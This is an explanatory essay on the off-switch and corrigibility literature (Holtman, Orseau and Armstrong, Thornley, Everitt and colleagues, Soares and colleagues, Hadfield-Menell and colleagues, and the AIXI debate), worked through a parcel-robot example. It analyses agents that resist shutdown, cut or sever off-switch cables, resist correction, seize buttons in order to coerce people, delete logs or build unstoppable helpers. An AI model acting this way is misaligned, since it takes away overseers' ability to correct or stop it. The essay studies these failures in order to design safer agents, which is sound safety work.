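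In the stop-button design, the real agent has two modes. In "go" it carries out the planned action, and in "stop" it does nothing. It switches permanently to "stop" if someone presses the button, if it runs past a time limit, or if its expected reward rises above a ceiling, which Holtman includes in case the agent's power suddenly grows. The planning world leaves these mechanisms out. The agent can predict that people there will press the button, but it plans to keep acting afterwards. The parcel robot would predict that the guard will press the switch and that it will then deliver parcels 6 to 10 as usual. It would therefore leave the wire alone, and stop when the real guard pressed the switch.

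Holtman distinguishes the real agent from the agent in the planning world, where the stop button does nothing. He uses this distinction to answer the objection that a sufficiently intelligent agent would see that the button limits its long-run reward and remove it. Only the planning-world agent has that reward function. If the real agent must have one too, it could be one point for every action the design prescribes. He acknowledges that any behaviour can be made to look rational in this way, so his reply shows that the design is consistent, but not that a system produced by training would have this structure.

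An agent of the kind described in Theorem 13 plans as if nobody will press the button, while an agent using Holtman's counterfactual planning plans as if a press will have no effect. Holtman's agent still takes the child in the aisle into account, but it also has to predict what people will do when they find that the button does not work. Holtman reports simulations of a related design in which people can use a terminal to change the agent's reward function. The terminal does not work in the planning world, and the simulated people there end up physically attacking the agent. The real agent could therefore act on predictions of an attack that real people, whose terminal works, have no reason to make.

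An agent can also have reasons to control the button other than staying on. In one of Holtman's examples, an agent that makes paperclips considers threatening to kill people unless they help. People in its planning world still believe the button works, so they are more likely to give in if the agent first blocks access to it. The best plan in the planning world may then include seizing the real button. Holtman says his design removes the agent's direct incentive to resist shutdown but leaves indirect ones like this one, and he recommends several layers of oversight.

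One of those layers relies on the agent planning as if it will not be shut down. Designers could install a special button that gives the agent more reward than it could gain by tampering with its own computer, and surround the button with alarms. Setting off these alarms would lose the agent less than setting off the ones around the computer. If the agent ever finds a way past alarms with little loss, it should go for the special button first, and pressing it shuts the agent down. The trap works because the agent's plans leave out the shutdown, so it has no reason to disable the trap beforehand.

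### Learning algorithms that disregard interruptions

Byrnes conceded that trial and error could teach an agent to resist shutdown. Whether it does depends partly on the learning algorithm. In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Orseau and Armstrong described a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying in a box from outside. It rains half the time, and when it rains a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside. An outdoor job then earns only 0.5 on average, so the robot learns to stay indoors, which its owners did not want.

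"Safely Interruptible Agents" (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) proposes making the interruption a change to the agent's own action. When someone presses the button, the agent takes a prescribed action, such as standing still, instead of the one it chose. To the agent, it looks as if it had decided to stand still. The paper calls an agent safely interruptible if, even after many interruptions, it learns to act in the way that would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again.

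Two standard algorithms, Q-learning and Sarsa, differ in this respect. Both keep a table that estimates, for each situation s and action a, the total reward Q(s, a) that will follow. After each action, they move the estimate towards the reward just received plus an estimate for the next situation, s′, which they multiply by a discount factor γ. Q-learning uses the best action available in the next situation, so its target is

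r + γ max Q(s′, a′), taken over all actions a′.

Sarsa uses the action a′ that the agent actually takes next, so its target is

r + γ Q(s′, a′).

In the parcel example γ is 1. Suppose the guard stops the robot by forcing it to stand still for the rest of the day. After five parcels the best next action is to keep delivering, which is worth five more parcels. Q-learning passes this figure back to the earlier steps even on days when the guard made the robot stand still, so it learns that leaving the wire alone is worth ten parcels and cutting it is worth nine. Sarsa passes back five on undisturbed days and zero on the others, so it learns that leaving the wire alone is worth 7.5, which is less than nine, and it learns to cut the wire. Q-learning is called off-policy because it can learn the best behaviour while the agent follows another, and Sarsa is called on-policy because it learns the value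 of what the agent actually does.

Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible when there are finitely many situations, the agent can get from any situation to any other, and it never stops exploring. They also show that a simple change makes Sarsa safely interruptible, and that an ideal, uncomputable learner can be made safely interruptible in deterministic environments. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, a 2017 follow-up on several agents that learn at once, also treats Q-learning as safely interruptible under conditions on exploration.

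The proof requires each press of the button to have some chance of failing, because the agent might never explore some situations if interruptions always succeeded. This chance shrinks to zero over time. Under one schedule that satisfies the proof, a press fails with probability c′/log t after t steps, where c′ is a constant between 0 and 1. If c′ is 1, a press still fails about 7 per cent of the time after a million steps. A smaller constant makes failures rarer, but the agent then explores less of what the interruptions prevent it from reaching.

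The result also depends on how the stop works. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) includes a small test in which a robot has to cross a warehouse. The robot earns 50 points for reaching the goal and loses one point for each step, up to a limit of 100 steps. The shortest route passes through a corridor where, half the time, an interruption holds the robot in place until the episode ends. A robot that is held loses about 100 points, so the average for this route is below −25. The robot can disable the interruption by stepping on a button, which only makes its route longer, so this plan earns the highest reward. The researchers score the robot by a separate measure that it can't see and that counts only the episodes without an interruption, so a detour to the button lowers its score.

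In this test the corridor holds the robot, so the interruption is part of the task, and Q-learning's disregard for interruptions does not help. Leike and colleagues trained two agents, A2C and Rainbow, on all their tests. Rainbow extends a deep-learning version of Q-learning. With some tuning, both agents learned to collect the visible reward quite well, but they did poorly on the hidden measures in the group of tests that includes the off-switch. The researchers expected this, since neither agent has a mechanism for handling such problems.

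An ordinary off-switch is more like the corridor than like an override of the robot's actions. If the guard cuts the power and the day ends with five parcels, a robot trained with Q-learning will be credited with five parcels and learn to cut the wire. For Orseau and Armstrong's result to apply, designers would have to keep the learning process running and treat the stop as something the robot did. Developers also often train language-model agents with policy-gradient methods, which, like Sarsa, are on-policy. Leike and colleagues say that such methods are not safely interruptible, although a simple modification can sometimes make them so.

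### Ignoring how likely each shutdown time is

In 2025 Thornley proposed a different way for agents to disregard shutdown. He would train them to have preferences only between courses of events that last equally long. Such an agent prefers delivering ten parcels to delivering nine on a ten-step day, but has no preference between a five-step day and a ten-step day. He argues that this, together with some other conditions, leads the agent to maximise expected utility while ignoring how likely each length is.

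On this view, the parcel robot gives fixed weights to stopping after step 5 and stopping after step 10, and cutting the wire doesn't change them. Suppose it believes that either could happen whatever it does, if only because the cut might fail. If it leaves the wire alone, it delivers five parcels on a short day and ten on a long one. If it cuts the wire, it delivers four and nine. It delivers one parcel fewer either way if it cuts the wire, so cutting is worse whatever the weights are. This holds even if the robot can influence whether the guard presses the button, because it ignores changes in the probability of a press.

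This robot also allows for an early stop when it plans its work. Suppose another route delivers nothing in the first five steps but twelve parcels by the end of the day. A robot that plans as if the guard will never press chooses that route, because twelve is more than ten. If the guard does press, it has delivered nothing. A robot that gives the two lengths equal weight values the new route at six parcels and the usual one at 7.5, so it keeps delivering parcels one at a time. Thornley's proposal would therefore avoid the kind of waste in Holtman's car factory, where the agent built a production line just before the press. The robot's preferences would still have to come from training, because nobody can simply write them into a large neural network.

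### Finding the switch in a learned model

All of these methods require somebody to specify what the agent should disregard. Armstrong and O'Rourke note that their methods work even if nobody fully understands the agent's reward. But to award the constant c, designers need a rule that takes a complete record of a run and gives the probability that Z happened in it. Such a rule is easy to write for a toy world, where the off-switch may be a single cell of a grid, but much harder if the agent has learned its own model of the world and nobody knows which parts represent the off-switch. Armstrong and O'Rourke say that designers have to apply the methods in the agent's model if it differs from the real world.

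A critic of Holtman's similarly objected that, to plan as if it will never stop, an agent seems to need a model with the fact that its own computer will stop removed, and engineers can't find that computer inside a black-box model. Holtman agreed that finding it would be hard but replied that his design does not require it. The learned function only has to predict how the surroundings respond to a given action. The planner supplies the actions, and it keeps supplying them after the button has been pressed. Ordinary code outside the learned model stops the agent, so engineers have nothing to remove from the model.

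This works only if the learned function uses the actions that the planner gives it. Holtman describes how the agent might learn about its own computer by observing it, or by reading its design documents on the internet. The learned function could then predict what that computer would do instead of using the planner's action. Both kinds of function could fit everything the agent has seen, because the planner's action and the predicted action have always been the same. If the learned function relied entirely on the model of the computer, the planner's choices would make no difference and the agent would freeze. If it relied on both, the agent would again have a reason to protect the button.

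Holtman's remedy is to have the agent sometimes act at random. The record then includes actions that the computer's usual policy would not have chosen, and a function that ignores the planner's action gets those cases wrong. He adds that learning systems usually learn simpler functions, which also helps. The argument is reasonable for an agent with a separate world-model and planner, if it explores enough. It is less clear how to apply it to an agent built from a language model, where a single network may both predict and choose, and engineers may have no separate planning world to edit.

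Learning errors can also restore the incentive without involving the agent's computer. In one of Holtman's examples, the agent wrongly learns that pressing the stop button will set off explosives in its paperclip factory, so it protects the button to save the factory. He considers such a large error unlikely if the learning system starts with a good model of its surroundings, but acknowledges that no technique eliminates the risk.

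### Whether the agent would keep the arrangement

An agent that can change its own program might remove whatever makes it disregard its switch. Armstrong and O'Rourke consider this for corrective payments like the one in the car factory. They note that deleting the payment would not change the agent's expected reward, so its reward would give it no reason to keep the payment. They suggest making the payment slightly unbalanced, which should make it more stable and would probably not change the agent's behaviour.

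Holtman found more resistance to change in his simulations, because his agent judges any change to its reward function by its current reward function. When he let the agent change the value of electric cars before the button press, without penalty, it was indifferent to new values that would not affect which cars it built and refused those that would. But it could still be bribed to delete the corrective payment. When a visitor offered it free petrol cars just before step 3, it refused four but accepted six. After deleting the payment, it started lobbying to delay the button press, as the uncorrected agent had done.

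Holtman then added a penalty of 10,000 points for any change to the reward function. The agent now refused 5,004 cars but accepted 5,006, so it took a larger bribe to change the function, but bribery still worked. A very large penalty might lead the agent to devote a lot of resources to protecting its reward function from unlikely accidents such as meteorite strikes, and someone could extort cars from it by threatening to change the function. Holtman's proof that his agent tolerates correction covers a broad range of simulated worlds, but it assumes that the agent will keep its reward function intact, and the bribe shows that this assumption can fail.

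A Q-learning agent is less likely to defend or remove the arrangement deliberately. Everitt and colleagues explain that an agent has a reason to preserve its goals only if, among other things, it can predict how a change to itself would affect its future behaviour. Q-learning assumes that the agent will always act optimally in future, so the agent doesn't meet this condition. It has no incentive to remove its disregard for interruptions, but also none to preserve it or to keep the off-switch working.

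An agent can also get around the arrangement by delegating, without changing it. The planner in Holtman's design maximizes only the reward it would get if the button did nothing, so if it builds a second agent to help, it is unlikely to give that agent a working button. Pressing the first agent's button would then leave the helper running. The ceiling on expected reward may stop the first agent before it finishes building a powerful helper, but Holtman says that the general problem of stopping every such helper in an emergency is unsolved.

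## The view that an unaware agent endangers itself and its safeguards

An agent that leaves its off-switch out of its plans has no reason to attack the switch, but it has no reason to protect it either. The same goes for the computer the agent runs on. Yudkowsky's prediction about the anvil concerned one idealised learner, AIXI. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) proves a similar result about any agent that plans as if its own program could never change.

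*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) lists ignorance among four ways to make an agent corrigible, meaning that it tolerates or assists correction and shutdown, citing the paper by Everitt and colleagues. But Everitt and colleagues themselves conclude that an agent with any chance of finding a way to modify itself must be able to predict what the modification will do.

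### Three ways to value an action

In a dualistic model, nothing the agent does can change the agent itself. Everitt and colleagues instead give each action a second part that sets the agent's policy from the next step on. If the agent picks its current policy again, it has not modified itself. The model covers deliberate changes, such as a humanoid robot plugging itself into a terminal to patch its own code, and accidental ones, such as a Mars rover running into a rock that damages its computer. A damaged computer chooses different actions from an intact one, so the collision gives the rover a new policy.

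The agent has a utility function u, which scores each step between 0 and 1, and its actions can change this function too. Let h be everything that has happened up to and including the present step. Let u and π be the agent's utility function and policy when it chooses an action, and u′ and π′ the ones it will have afterwards. V(h, π) is the value the agent expects from all later steps if policy π chooses the actions, γ is the discount factor, and E stands for the average over possible responses. The paper defines three agents, which value an action as follows:

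Hedonistic: E[u′(h) + γV(h, π)]

Ignorant: E[u(h) + γV(h, π)]

Realistic: E[u(h) + γV(h, π′)]

The hedonistic agent scores each outcome with the utility function it will have when that outcome occurs. The ignorant agent uses its present utility function and predicts that its present policy will choose all its later actions, even if it modifies itself. The realistic agent also uses its present utility function, but predicts the actions that the modified policy would choose.

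Everitt and colleagues say that agents based on the dualistic model are typically ignorant. But they say an agent whose world-model includes self-modification could still plan with the ignorant formula, much as a robot with effective disbelief plans as if its off-switch will not work.

### Why an ignorant agent may wreck itself

Theorem 15 of the paper states that an ignorant agent expects the same value whether or not it modifies itself. Suppose two actions have the same outward part, but one leaves the agent's policy unchanged and the other replaces it with a much worse one. The surroundings respond only to the outward part, so the agent expects the same response to both actions. The utility function takes account only of outward actions and responses, so it gives the present step the same score. The agent values later steps by working out what its present policy would do, so the replacement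 doesn't affect their value either.

Suppose the parcel robot has delivered its first parcel and can reach the next shelf through either of two doorways. They are equally quick, but one has a low beam that will hit the robot's computer and stop the robot for the rest of the day. An ignorant robot expects to deliver ten parcels in total whichever doorway it uses, while a realistic robot expects to deliver ten if it uses the clear doorway and one if it uses the other.

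Under the theorem, an ignorant agent is indifferent to damaging itself rather than inclined to do so, so the outcome depends on how its program breaks ties, and a tie can come up at any step. The agent is indifferent only if the damage has no other drawback that it can predict. A rover that runs into a rock loses time, and an ignorant rover might steer round the rock for that reason alone. The agent overlooks only damage that shows up in its own later choices. If the doorway with the beam were even slightly quicker, the ignorant robot would choose it every time.

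### The agent that avoids damage also avoids correction

The hedonistic agent has a different weakness, which is that it gains by changing its own utility function. Everitt and colleagues describe an agent that plays chess by typing moves into a text interface and earns a reward for winning. It finds a bug that lets it type a command changing its utility function to one that always returns 1. By Theorem 14, such a change is optimal for a hedonistic agent. Its expected value is then 1/(1 − γ), the highest possible, or 10 if γ is 0.9. After that it no longer cares about chess, and in the worst case it cares only about surviving to enjoy its score. Everitt and colleagues call this a survival agent and compare it to computer viruses, which are very simple but can already be hard to stop.

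A realistic chess agent would not type the command, because it predicts that the changed agent would play worse chess and judges that outcome by its present utility function. Theorem 16 generalises this. If the agent's first policy is the best one by the realistic formula, every policy it later adopts will also choose the best available actions as judged by the original utility function. The proof shows step by step that the agent rejects any policy that would choose a worse action in some situation the agent might meet, because adopting that policy has a lower value.

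Everitt and colleagues summarise the three agents in a table, given here in words.

| Agent | Utility function used for the future | Policy used to predict later actions | Effect on self-modification | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | Future | Either, with the same result | Promotes it | Becomes a survival agent |
| Ignorant | Present | Present | Indifferent | Damages itself |
| Realistic | Present | Future | Discourages it | Resists modification |

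Only the realistic agent reliably avoids damaging itself, but it also resists correction. Suppose a technician will reprogram the parcel robot to sort letters if it drives past the workshop after step 5. The realistic robot expects to deliver five parcels on that route and ten on an equally quick route that bypasses the workshop, so it takes the second route. It avoids the low beam by the same calculation. The ignorant robot expects to deliver ten parcels on either route, so the technician has a fair chance of catching it.

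Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that if the original utility function is wrong and the designers want to change it, a realistic agent will resist. It may turn itself into an agent that no longer learns, if learning would change its goals. They find that self-modification is harmless for realistic agents, but they measure harm by the original utility function, which they assume captures what people want. Foresight is purely a benefit only if that assumption holds, because then nobody needs to correct the agent's goals. Otherwise, foresight helps the agent keep the wrong goals.

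Foresight is also less reliable when the agent's choices are slightly imperfect. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, examined agents whose choices may fall short of the best by up to a small amount ε. Because the agent discounts the future, it counts a loss of L that is t − 1 steps away as only γ^(t−1) × L. An agent that overlooks losses of up to ε might therefore accept a change that leads to a loss of ε/γ^(t−1) by step t. If γ is 0.9 and ε is 0.01, this loss can grow from 0.01 at the first step to 10 by step 67, which is everything the agent could have earned from then on.

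The loss from imperfect knowledge does not compound in this way. With the same numbers, an error of 0.01 in the utility function causes a loss of at most 0.2, however long the agent runs. Tětek and colleagues stress that their figures are worst cases for an agent that can change itself in any way at any time. They assume that nobody can correct the agent, and see their result as a reason for more research on how to correct agents.

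### The cable on the warehouse floor

Everitt and colleagues wrote about damage to the agent itself, but their argument also applies to safeguards, the equipment and software that let people watch, correct or stop an agent. Suppose the cable for the parcel robot's off-switch runs across the warehouse floor. A shortcut over the cable would let the robot deliver eleven parcels a day instead of ten, but its wheels would sever the cable, and the guard could no longer stop the robot by pressing the switch.

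The unaware robot takes the shortcut because it yields eleven parcels instead of ten. This severs the cable, which the robot registers only as a bump in the floor. The robot left the cable alone when cutting it took an extra step and meant one fewer parcel. The condition for disabling the switch is still p(n − k) > c. The unaware robot puts p, the chance of a press, at 0, and the shortcut makes c, the cost of disabling the switch, equal to −1, so the condition is met.

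The robot with effective disbelief knows what the cable is for but takes the shortcut anyway, because it plans as if the guard will never press the switch. Giving it a fixed reward for a press would not help, since by Armstrong and O'Rourke's theorem that leads to the same choices as effective disbelief. The preferences that Thornley proposes would not help either if the extra parcel comes early in the day, because the shortcut then yields more parcels whether the day is short (six instead of five) or long (eleven instead of ten).

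Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, expect much more of an agent. They think a corrigible agent should at least tolerate, and preferably assist, attempts to change it or turn it off. It should not try to manipulate or deceive its programmers, and any new systems it builds should be corrigible too. It should also tend to repair broken safety measures, or at least notify the programmers. The unaware robot cannot do this because it does not know that the cable is a safety measure. The robot with effective disbelief could report the damage but would not use a step to do so.

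Soares and colleagues also proved a general version of the cable example. Their agent has one utility function for its normal work and another that rewards it for shutting down properly when someone presses the button. A correction to its utility, like the one in Holtman's car factory, makes the agent expect the same value whether or not someone presses the button. Under their Theorem 6, this agent accepts any loss in its ability to shut down, however large, in exchange for any gain in its normal work, however small.

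An adjustment to the agent's score makes up for the loss from failing to shut down. Suppose that shutting down properly scores 100 and failing to shut down scores 0. Without a press, the agent scores 10 if the cable is intact and 11 if it is severed. With a press, an intact cable gives it 100 plus an adjustment of 10 − 100, which makes 10, and a severed cable gives it 0 plus an adjustment of 11 − 0, which makes 11. Severing the cable therefore looks one point better whether or not anyone presses the button. In the paper's example, an agent that writes the software for heavy machinery on a building site would not accept the slightest inconvenience to make the machines stop when someone presses the button.

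This agent might even remove a safeguard that is not in its way. Suppose a coin toss is worth 10 to it on heads and nothing on tails, and a mechanism presses the shutdown button if the coin lands heads. Because the agent assumes the button will not be pressed, it must assume the coin will land tails, so it expects 0. Without the mechanism it expects 5, so it has a reason to remove the mechanism. In the warehouse, the mechanism could be an alarm that stops the robot when its parcel count is suspiciously high. An unaware robot would have no reason to touch this alarm, so here effective disbelief is worse than ignorance. Soares and colleagues suggest that some form of counterfactual reasoning might solve the problem. Holtman's later design, in which the agent plans as if a press would have no effect, seems to avoid it, but that agent would still sever the cable.

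Carey and Everitt (2023) also note in *Human Control* that agents with corrective payments need not preserve equipment that they would use only during a shutdown. They describe an improved method, causal indifference, which Taylor proposed in 2016. The agent plans for both a press and no press but ignores its own influence on which happens. Its score might be the number of parcels it would deliver without a press, minus k if a press would fail to stop it. The parcel robot then values leaving the cable alone at 10 and taking the shortcut at 11 − k, so any k above 1 protects the cable. If someone else had severed the cable and mending it took one step, the robot would mend it for any k above 1, since mending scores 9 and leaving it severed scores 10 − k.

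This robot cannot be ignorant, because it needs an accurate idea of what the cable does. It meets the demand for repairs only for equipment that carries out a shutdown. It has no reason to keep the guard informed, because it disregards its influence on whether he presses the switch. If the camera he uses to watch the aisles broke, the robot would not fix it.

### A reason to keep the switch

Under causal indifference, the agent protects the cable because its designers chose a penalty. In the off-switch game of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot's doubt about what benefits the human gives it a reason of its own to protect the cable. The robot can act without giving the human a say, propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off, or switch itself off, which is worth 0.

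Suppose the robot believes that the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 6 − 4 = 2. If the human knows the true value and stops the robot whenever the action would do harm, waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. The off-switch is therefore worth four points to the robot.

Suppose the robot could gain 1 point by taking a shortcut that severs the cable. It would then have to act without the human's decision, for a total of 3 points, so it goes the long way round and gets 6. If it found the cable already severed, it would give up as many as 4 points to repair it before proposing the action. It therefore does what Soares and colleagues ask for without a rule about cables.

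To have a reason to wait for the human, the robot has to know both that the switch exists and that the human's decision depends on whether the action is good. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues contrast a human pressing the switch with a random event such as a lightning strike, which, like the guard's coin toss, gives the robot no reason to wait.

Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, similarly distinguishes two kinds of agents that know people can override them. One kind regards its goal as settled and does not expect people to correct its goal or its mistakes. For this agent, the possibility of an override is a disadvantage, almost whatever its goal is. A goal of protecting human welfare would rule out killing the people who hold the veto, but not influencing them so that they never use it. Under the conditions of the off-switch game, an agent that is unsure of its goal prefers to defer to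 people. Clark acknowledges dispute over how many real systems regard their goals as settled.

### What if the human is wrong?

People do not always press an off-switch at the right time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of an autonomous car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car's task is clear and the toddler would be a poor judge of its driving, so showing the toddler a big red off-switch would be irresponsible.

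Wängberg and colleagues worked out the value of waiting for a fallible human. If the human makes the right decision with probability r, waiting in the example is worth

0.6 × r × 10 − 0.4 × (1 − r) × 10 = 10r − 4.

This is more than the 2 points for acting at once only if r is above 0.6. The extra point for severing the cable raises that threshold to 0.7, so a robot that thinks the human is right two times out of three takes the shortcut.

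The type of mistake the human makes also matters. Suppose the human always stops a harmful action but also stops a third of the good ones. Waiting is then worth 0.6 × 2/3 × 10 = 4, so the robot still leaves the cable intact. If the human allows every action, waiting is worth only 2, the same as acting at once, and the robot severs the cable to gain the extra point. The robot therefore has no reason to keep a human in charge who approves everything it proposes.

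The robot's choice also depends on its confidence. Suppose it puts the probability that the action is good at 0.95. Acting at once is worth 9, and waiting for a human who never errs is worth 9.5. A gain of one point from severing the cable is now enough to make acting better than waiting, because it raises the value of acting to 10. Acting is sensible if the robot's confidence is justified, but the off-switch matters most when it isn't. Carey and Everitt list inaccurate initial beliefs among the reasons why such a robot might ignore instructions.

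Soares and colleagues had already raised a deeper version of this objection in 2015. An agent can be uncertain about what people want and still be sure how to find out. Their example is an agent that is supposed to maximise people's inner satisfaction. It would study whether opiates or stimulants work better, and would resist programmers who tried to switch it off to stop the drugging. It would treat their objections only as evidence of low satisfaction, which it could raise with drugs.

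The robot might also be able to find out the value of the action without asking the human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say an important limitation of their model is that the human's decision is the robot's only source of information. If the robot can look up the answer in the warehouse records, it can cut the cable, gain a point, check the records, and act only if the action is good. This plan is worth 7, compared with 6 for waiting for the human.

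Designers can't solve all this by making the robot as uncertain as possible, because a robot that is much less certain than its evidence justifies keeps asking about things it should have worked out for itself. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, this extra uncertainty gave the robot a stronger incentive to wait but made it less useful, especially when it had more actions to choose from.

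### Putting safeguards out of reach

Those who see ignorance as a protection can reply that a robot that can't reach the cable doesn't need a reason to spare it. The owners could run the cable along the ceiling. The unaware robot would then take the shorter route and deliver eleven parcels, and the off-switch would still work.

Ignorance makes the cable much easier to protect. Soares and colleagues advise against building a system that wants to resist its creators and relying on barriers to stop it, because a system smarter than people might find a way round barriers that look solid. The warning does not apply to the unaware robot, which has no wish to resist and is not looking for the cable, so a barrier only has to prevent accidents. An informed robot that wanted to stay on might look for a way past the barrier, such as a ladder.

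The reply works if the designers know everything the agent can affect, and if what it can affect does not change. It works for MuZero, which can only make moves in a game. It is weaker for an agent that acquires new tools, or that people keep connecting to new systems. Everitt and colleagues expect it to be hard to keep highly intelligent agents from finding ways to modify themselves, so they prefer agents that don't want to. Tětek and colleagues add that even a limited ability to self-modify might grow into an almost unlimited one if the agent runs for long enough.

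The safeguard must also be separate from the things the agent uses in its work. A cable and a delivery route are easy to separate, but a software agent may share a disk, a network and a set of permissions with the programs that monitor it. If someone asked it to free up disk space, it might delete the log of its actions because the log was the largest file. The designers could prevent this by keeping the log on another machine that the agent can't write to, but they would have to think of every such file in advance. The agent's own computer is harder to protect, because the agent can't work without it.

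An off switch may not be enough even if it is intact. Carey and Everitt note that shutting down a simple system is fine, but that shutting down a system could be dangerous if it runs an electricity network and useless if it has passed its work on to other agents.

Instead of moving the cable, the designers could make the robot stop if the cable is damaged. The cable could carry a constant signal that the robot needs in order to keep moving. This follows Holtman's suggestion that an agent should treat a missing message as a button press. The unaware robot would take the shortcut, sever the cable and stop, so its owners would lose the rest of the day's parcels but keep control of the robot. A robot that learned by trial and error would also learn to avoid the cable, because it would deliver fewer parcels on days when it crossed the cable, though the same kind of learning could teach it to avoid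 the guard. This arrangement only protects safeguards whose failure is easy to detect automatically. If the robot knocked a camera so that it showed the guard the wrong aisle, the signal would continue, and an unaware robot would not know there was anything to report.

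## Whether a learning agent comes to model itself: the dispute over AIXI

Owners who rely on an agent's ignorance of its off-switch need to know how long that ignorance will last. Critics of AIXI, Hutter's idealised learner, think it would never come to see itself as a thing that can break. Hutter thinks it would learn enough to protect itself. Nobody will ever run AIXI, but it has unlimited computing power, so if it could not overcome a fault by learning, more data or faster chips would not fix the same fault in a more modest agent of that design.

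### What AIXI assumes about its own future

At each step t, AIXI takes an action aₜ and receives a percept eₜ, which is an observation together with a reward rₜ. It plans up to a last step m. In the form that Wyeth and Hutter use, AIXI picks the action aₜ with the highest value of

Σ(eₜ) max(aₜ₊₁) Σ(eₜ₊₁) … max(aₘ) Σ(eₘ) (rₜ + … + rₘ) × M(e₁…eₘ | a₁…aₘ).

M is the weight AIXI gives to a complete series of percepts if it takes the actions a₁ to aₘ. AIXI calculates M by adding up 2^(−L) for every computer program that would print those percepts in response to those actions, where L is the program's length in bits. Each extra bit halves a program's weight, so short programs dominate. A program that got any past percept wrong adds nothing. The bracket holds the total reward from now on. Each Σ sums over the possible next percepts, and each max picks the action that would be best once that percept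 has arrived.

Each max in the formula stands for a later choice by AIXI, which the formula computes by repeating the same calculation at that step with all of AIXI's memories intact. The programs behind M output only percepts and take AIXI's actions as given, so none of them can express the hypothesis that AIXI will choose badly at step 7 because something has hit its computer.

Suppose the parcel robot uses this formula and considers the doorway with the low beam that would smash its computer. For the steps after the beam, the formula still uses the command "deliver" as input, and the shortest program that fits the past still outputs a delivered parcel. So this robot, like the ignorant one, expects to lose nothing by going through the doorway.

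### Bensinger's argument that data will not help

In Bensinger's dialogue, AIXI's fictional defender Xia proposes giving the agent better data by attaching a scanner that reads its computer's transistors one at a time and feeds the readings in as observations. The agent would then learn how its body works and how its hardware states correlate with what it sees and does.

Bensinger accepts that the agent would learn all this but denies that this would solve the problem. The agent would predict the scanner's readings very well but still calculate its later actions as if they followed from its present memories, because the equation requires it to. He calls this resistance structural, meaning that neither more data nor more computing power would remove it.

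Xia then suggests that a person watch the agent and press a punishment button whenever it nears a cliff, so that it learns to keep away without understanding death. Bensinger objects that the agent learns what its trainers consider deadly, so it has no reason to avoid a danger they would not notice. It also learns to fear small, passing punishments, and might still jump to find out whether there is a large reward at the bottom. It may even notice that punishments come only when a hand is near the button, and test the cliff when nobody is there. Xia proposes a very large punishment to deter the agent from jumping for a possible reward. Bensinger grants that a punishment about as large as all the reward the agent could still earn would keep it from destroying itself, but says that fear of it might then dominate the agent's actions. He still doubts the plan because it depends on a person tricking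 an excellent predictor into expecting a punishment that would not happen.

Bensinger also argues that AIXI cannot learn from what happens to others. A person who sees someone else suffer brain damage concludes something about her own brain because she takes herself to be the same kind of thing. AIXI's hypotheses are all computable programs and AIXI is not computable, so none of its hypotheses is exactly like AIXI. A commenter asked why two such agents could not recognise each other using cameras and mirrors. The reply was that destroying one would not interrupt the other's input, so the survivor would see it as just another event. The commenter then proposed plugging several computable versions of AIXI into each other's observations and rewards. If an anvil hit one of them, the others would receive garbage from it. The shortest explanation of all the streams might be a single rule that produces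 them all, and an agent that adopted this rule would avoid anvils. This proposal is harder to dismiss because it relies on AIXI's own preference for short programs.

### Hutter's answer

The fullest account of Hutter's answer comes second-hand from a commenter on Bensinger's dialogue, who had discussed the anvil problem with Hutter but did not claim to speak for him. In the commenter's rough summary, an agent forms a self-model by watching its own actions through its camera, as a person writing can see the hand that holds the pen. On this account, AIXI may find no short description of its own choices, but it will find one for their visible results. It will therefore build a model of its hardware, except perhaps for the part that produces and stores the choices.

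In later conversations with Cole Wyeth, Hutter maintained that AIXI would not drop an anvil on its own head. He argued that people historically believed in an immaterial soul and mostly got along fine, so dualism need not be a problem in practice. The comparison leaves out pain, which warns people of damage before it becomes serious. People who cannot feel pain do injure themselves badly. Engineers could give a robot sensors that lower its reward when something strikes its casing, but the robot would then avoid damage partly because of those sensors, whereas Hutter attributes the avoidance to learning.

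AIXI may not need a model of the part that produces its choices, so the exception in the commenter's summary may not concede the argument, even though an anvil would smash that part. An AIXI specialist, whose anonymous comments Bensinger published, described a fault that makes the right arm move when the agent commands the left. AIXI would believe it had commanded the left arm and see the right one move. For AIXI, that is a world with a different rule, and its hypotheses include every such rule that a computer could follow. The specialist treated death in the same way, as a black screen with the worst possible reward forever after. AIXI can therefore represent what the beam would do to its rewards without representing that the beam would hit AIXI.

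Whether the robot would give that possibility enough weight depends on the length of the programs. Suppose that in the shortest program that fits the robot's past, commands always work, and that adding a rule that makes them fail permanently under the beam takes 20 more bits. The longer program then has about a millionth of the weight of the shorter one. Both fit everything the robot has seen, so with nine parcels at stake, it would risk the beam to gain about a hundred-thousandth of a parcel.

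Now suppose that engineers first briefly interrupt a chip that carries the robot's commands, ten times, and the arm fails to respond each time. A program without a rule about the chip has to list the failures one by one, which takes 50 bits if each entry takes 5. A general rule that commands fail when the chip is out of order might take 20. The program with the general rule is 30 bits shorter, so it gets about a billion times as much weight. The robot now has good reason to expect trouble if something hits the chip.

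AIXI does not yet have a reason to expect the trouble to be permanent. The arm recovered after every test, and Bensinger argues that an agent whose bad spells have always ended will find it simplest to predict that the next one will end too. He compares it to someone who has had a run of bizarre accidents while making toast, who does not conclude that the universe will end at the next attempt. Hutter's side has to rely on further evidence, such as broken machines that never recover, and on AIXI's ability to apply that evidence to its own commands.

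### Harm that no agent can learn from twice

Several commenters thought Bensinger had blamed dualism for a problem that every learner has. An agent can learn well by trial and error if it can recover from its mistakes, but it has to know about irreversible ones in advance, whether or not it has a self-model. On this view, the solution is prior knowledge, which evolution and parents give to a child and engineers would have to give to a robot.

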